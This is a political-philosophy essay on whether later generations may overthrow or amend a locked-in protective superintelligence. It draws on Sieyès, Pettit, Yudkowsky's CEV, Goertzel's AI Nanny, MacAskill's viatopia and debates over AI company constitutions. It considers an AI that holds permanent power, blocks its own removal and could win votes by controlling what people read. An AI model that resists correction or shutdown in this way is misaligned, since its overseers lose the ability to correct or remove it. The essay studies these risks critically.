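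These claims are about what is feasible, and the authors say little about what is likely. They assume that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces, and that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They are less sure about faithful execution than about the other two steps, because they cannot rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. They also accept that hardly anyone may want to build an institution whose goals they could never change.

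They add that an institution could defeat every revolt and still change its rules when people voted to change them. The founders of the hypothetical guardian could have allowed amendments without reducing its power to protect humanity. The founders instead chose lock-in, a state in which some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change, though the guardian didn't need lock-in to protect humanity.

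### A right without the power to use it

Sieyès held that a nation could remake its constitution by any procedure it liked, and he assumed that some procedure would always work. That assumption would fail under a protective superintelligence that prevented people from settling Mars. The people who wanted to go could elect extraordinary representatives and adopt a new charter by an enormous majority, and the superintelligence would still turn back their ships.

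Whether later generations have a right to overthrow a protective superintelligence depends on what such a right includes. It could mean that their decision has authority, so that anyone who disregarded it would be usurping power. They could have that kind of right even if they were too weak to enforce it. If Dorr's voters really were the people of Rhode Island, they still were after his cannon failed to fire.

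The right could also mean that people who tried to remove the guardian would do nothing wrong. But this permission is worth little when removing the guardian is impossible, and most theories of revolution condemn a violent revolt that has no chance of success.

Most usefully, a right to overthrow the arrangement could mean that somebody owes later generations a workable way to change its terms. Only the founders could have provided one, and they had to do it before the superintelligence took control. The right would therefore mainly concern what the founders must do in advance, whereas a right of revolution against an ordinary tyranny mainly concerns what the victims may do. The founders can owe this to people who are not yet born, just as someone who buries explosives in a field can wrong a child who is born ten years later and digs them up.

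### The case for a right to overthrow

Sieyès would call the ban on amendments void, because a nation cannot sign away its will. Jefferson would add that nobody alive had agreed to it. Madison's argument that people tacitly assent by not objecting fails here, because an objection could have no effect.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes up the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody else has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. By this standard, even a perfectly benevolent guardian dominates people who have no effective way to contest what it does.

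A defender of the guardian could reply that it has no arbitrary power, because it can only apply its charter. If the designers had made it incapable of doing anything else, the AI would not be a master in Pettit's sense. But the living would then be subject to the founders, whose decisions they also cannot contest.

People already accept rule by experts they cannot fully understand, such as central bankers, but Rost argues that legislatures can still monitor a central bank, judge its performance and take back its powers. Each of these checks requires people to tell good work from bad. If a superintelligence is too far ahead of them for that, they may lose all the checks at once, including the ability to judge when to dismiss it.

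This may be too pessimistic about a guardian with a narrow task, since people could recognize a failure, such as the destruction of a city, without following the guardian's reasoning. Success would be harder to judge, because after a century without a catastrophe, people could not easily tell whether the guardian had prevented one or none would have happened anyway. They would need to know this to decide whether they still needed a guardian.

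One argument for keeping this right, which doesn't depend on any theory of freedom, is that the founders may be wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) complained that people who proposed moral principles for AI never planned for having chosen the wrong ones. He thought that later generations might look back with horror on ordinary practices of his own time. If the men who ratified the Massachusetts constitution in 1780 had been able to preserve their political order perfectly, they would have preserved its exclusion of women and slaves. The founders of a protective superintelligence might well be wiser, but they would have to be right about everything they made permanent.

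### The case against

The table uses invented rates for humanity's yearly risk of extinction: 0.1% without the guardian, 0.01% with it, and 0.02% with a guardian whose terms people can revise, on the assumption that mistakes in revising them double the guardian's yearly risk. If the yearly risk *r* never changes, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| | Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Survives 1,000 years |
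|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 0.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% | 36.8% |
| Guardian with revisable terms | 0.02% | 98.0% | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| Guardian with fixed terms | 0.01% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

Over a century, the fixed guardian raises the chance of survival from about 90% to 99%. In a world of ten billion people, that saves about 850 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later.

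Overthrowing the protective superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including the 30% who did not want to go to Mars. Later generations never agreed to its protection or to losing it. If the revolt led to extinction, the rebels would have decided the future more completely than any constitution could, because no one would be left to reverse their decision.

The rebels also could not claim to act for their whole generation, because no generation acts as one. Suppose that 52% of voters would remove the guardian this year, but only 48% would in ten years. If the guardian could not be restored, this year's majority would bind the later one, which is what it accuses the founders of doing.

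Some people want a single powerful actor to guide humanity through the dangerous period because they fear extinction. William MacAskill, a philosopher who studies the long-term future, calls this "not an insane view" in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), but he rejects it because any single actor probably has mistaken moral beliefs. He also thinks that people with total power reflect less well on their values, since reflection tends to come from dealing with others. His examples are human dictators, whose vices an AI might not share, but the founders who wrote the AI's terms would have held great power when they did so.

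The calculation leaves out several things that could reverse its result:

- **The guardian might itself be the catastrophe.** If there is more than about an 8.6% chance that it destroys humanity at the start, people have a better chance of surviving the century without it.
- **The risk without a guardian might fall.** People could develop better defences or make treaties that work. The figures for 500 and 1,000 years depend heavily on the assumption that they never do.
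- **Survival is not the only thing that matters.** A century under a guardian that enforced slavery would count as a success.
- **A guardian might discourage other precautions.** If people relied on it completely and it then failed, they could be worse prepared than if they had never had one.

Even if its assumptions are right, the calculation supports much less than the founders want. It makes a strong case against removing the guardian without replacing it. But revisable terms provide most of the same protection, and over a century the ban on amendments adds only about one percentage point to the chance of survival. The gap widens over longer periods, but the chance that the founders made a mistake also grows. Revision may be far more dangerous than the table assumes, but the founders would have to show why, and why the danger extends to every term in the charter. They might be able to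 justify a permanent ban on extinction-level weapons this way, but a permanent ban on living on Mars looks much harder to defend.

### Who decides that the people want a change?

A guardian that accepts revision must be able to recognise a genuine demand for it. If the guardian decides whether the people have spoken, it judges a dispute about its own powers, which Sieyès thought no constituted body could do. If a human institution decides, a faction can try to capture that institution, and control of the guardian would be a much bigger prize than control of Venezuela. If most claims to speak for the people are false, as in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a guardian that gave way easily would mostly obey factions.

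Yudkowsky's early proposal, *extrapolated volition*, was for the AI to work out what people would want if they understood more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. *Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to everyone. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

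Yudkowsky did not intend this as a majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI would also need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. He was already revising some of these rules while he wrote, but he insisted that if people's extrapolated wishes were against the whole arrangement, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down.

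This would correct a founding error without a revolt or even a petition, but only the AI could certify the demand. It could tell the people who want to settle Mars that they would change their minds if they knew more, and it might be right. A populist who loses an election can also say that he knows what the people really want. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protests, though he thought that different precautions applied to AI. Perhaps an AI could predict people's considered wishes, but they would still have to take its word for the result.

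A faction could exploit the scheme at the beginning, because the programmers choose the first definition of what people would want, and Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. A faction with intense and settled views might also block changes that a larger but less certain group wanted. Later generations have a further complaint, because Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, bases it on the wishes of "currently existing humans". People born afterwards would depend on what the founding generation, on reflection, would want for them. That may well include freedom to choose for themselves, but the founding generation would still decide whether they had it.

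In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more modest guardian. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and would have access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to create a much more powerful AI safely, and it would have to give up control within 200 years.

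A fixed term removes the need to prove that the people want the guardian to go. But 200 years is nearly seven of the thirty-year terms that Jefferson's formula now gives, so several generations would live and die under the original arrangement. Goertzel called the figure somewhat arbitrary. The Nanny would also hand control to a more intelligent AI, so people would still need a way to choose that AI and its terms. In a 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considered a version that would prevent runaway growth in machine intelligence forever.

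During its term, the Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew about it beforehand. The AI would again judge what people thought. The rule might also restrain new actions without letting people end an old policy. Opposition from 55% of the population might not count as a strong majority. The Nanny would also have to stay open to suggestions from "intelligent, thoughtful humans" that it was misreading its goals. A faction could exploit this by persuading the Nanny that only its own members qualified.

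Goertzel expected that a Nanny would need either cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party installing it without asking anyone else. The second would be a seizure of power by the usual definition, even if the party meant well. He conceded that nobody could specify a Nanny's goals perfectly but argued that the alternatives might be worse. The encyclopedia entry *nanny ai* reports another objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They thought that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a much more powerful AI safe, so it might not provide the time Goertzel wanted.

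In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) warned that rulers can end up with permanent power even if they don't start with it. A world government might first secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and then use those to secure forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

Suppose rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. If the chance stays at 10% in every later period, they are certain to lose power eventually. If they can halve it each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. A people that waits to see whether a temporary guardian becomes permanent may therefore miss its best opportunity to object.

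MacAskill hopes to use the same process for a better purpose. His goal is *viatopia*, a state from which society can still steer towards a very good future without having decided what that future is. He suggests that, once AI reaches human level and is safely aligned, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month constitutional convention. The delegates might adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it, taking longer if they needed to. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill compared this to the American convention of 1787, which he credits with fixing a decision-making process and leaving room to experiment.

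Only this one of the three proposals lets people decide for themselves, through representatives, what comes next. But the leading country sends the invitations and holds most of the power while the delegates talk. Some of the invited governments would have come to power without free elections, so their delegates could hardly speak for their people. A faction could also use the renewals to make the arrangement permanent. In a comment on the post, Jacob Watts pointed out that a one-month arrangement followed by a one-year one looks like a slide into lock-in. MacAskill can reply that each renewal is a fresh decision, but this is true only if the people renewing it can refuse.

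The Condorcet plan is a partial remedy. The guardian's basic protection could stay in force while the delegates argued, so nobody could threaten to let it lapse. The other terms would expire unless people renewed them, which would make it harder for a faction to block change by refusing to meet.

None of these proposals settles how people could certify their own demand. Rost suggests a useful standard, that humans should be able to override the AI using only their own abilities. Counting paper ballots in a village hall meets that standard. Holding two votes several years apart would give people time to reconsider before they did anything irreversible. But an accurate count would not be enough if the guardian wrote most of what the voters read or advised them in private, because it could win every vote honestly by being more persuasive than its opponents. To decide freely, people would need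 sources of information that the guardian did not control, and after relying on it for a century, they might no longer have any.

### Who writes the constitutions of today's AI models?

A smaller version of this dispute has already begun. AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Claude is not a guardian, and companies can still withdraw or retrain their models. But MacAskill thinks that today's documents may set precedents for the character of a superintelligence, in which case drafting such a document would be "like writing instructions to god".

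Anthropic published a 79-page version in January 2026. It ranks the company's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then those of ordinary users. It also directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, the political economist Hall (2026) praises Anthropic's document but denies that it is a constitution. He objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. He compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose enlightened views did not bind his successors. The town of Concord made much the same complaint in 1776 about a constitution that the legislature could alter.

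The power to rewrite the document is also valuable, because Anthropic will surely find mistakes in it. Making the first draft permanent would repeat the error of the guardian's founders. Hall's complaint is sound because it concerns who holds that power and does not ask Anthropic to give up revision.

As a first step, he proposes an outside board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to safety tests and internal discussions. The board might be able to delay the release of a model for 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. This would make it harder for a faction inside the company to act in secret. But somebody has to choose the members, and a board that can only delay a release doesn't let the public write anything.

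Hall cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, as an example of outside enforcement by contract. Stanger (2026), however, argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. She writes that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Hall would presumably agree that a board needs more independence, since he wants one that the company can neither dismiss nor bypass, but Stanger's example shows that such independence may be difficult to get.

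Stanger puts more weight on the ability to leave, and wants people to be able to take their history with an AI system to a competing provider. She also describes small AI systems that serve a library or historical society and shut down after three years unless the institution's board votes to renew them. These protections work well when users have alternatives and the system can stop without serious harm. Neither condition would hold under a worldwide guardian, which might have to prevent people from leaving and whose sudden shutdown could be a disaster.

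The legal scholar Gilad Abiri goes further than Hall, arguing that the public should help to write the documents. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), he accepts that Anthropic has been open about its intentions, but says that publishing a document does not make its writers accountable to the people it affects. He adds that Anthropic's constitution does not cover some specialised models, including those for the US military. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic relied on its contract, not its constitution, in refusing to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

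Abiri's main evidence that the public could take part is a 2023 experiment. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social measures than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri objects that Anthropic's 2026 document doesn't mention the experiment.

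The experiment shows that public drafting is practical, but less about who should have the final say. The half that did not overlap may have covered different subjects without contradicting Anthropic's principles. The participants were all American, while people use Claude in dozens of countries. Anthropic also organised the exercise and could ignore the result, much as a government can ignore a public consultation.

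Abiri's alternative, Public Constitutional AI, would give citizens a direct part in drafting the principles. He also suggests that public bodies could interpret them in particular cases and that the law could require companies to train their models accordingly. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that people should be able to recognise who wrote the rules, understand the reasons for them and get an impartial review when they object. He uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that people believe those in power exercise it rightfully. Winning that belief is a sensible aim for present systems, but it would be a poor test of a guardian, which might be able to persuade people of almost anything about itself.

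Public authorship also gives a faction the chance to take control of an AI constitution. If a national government controlled the drafting body, a president who claimed a popular mandate could rewrite the instructions of every AI model in the country. MacAskill prefers to have several democracies write the constitution together, because they are unlikely all to become authoritarian and would have less reason to make the AI loyal to one head of state. But one government could then block a change that most people in the other countries wanted, unless the members agreed beforehand to decide by majority. Even with majority rule, people outside the coalition would live with an AI whose constitution they had no part in writing.
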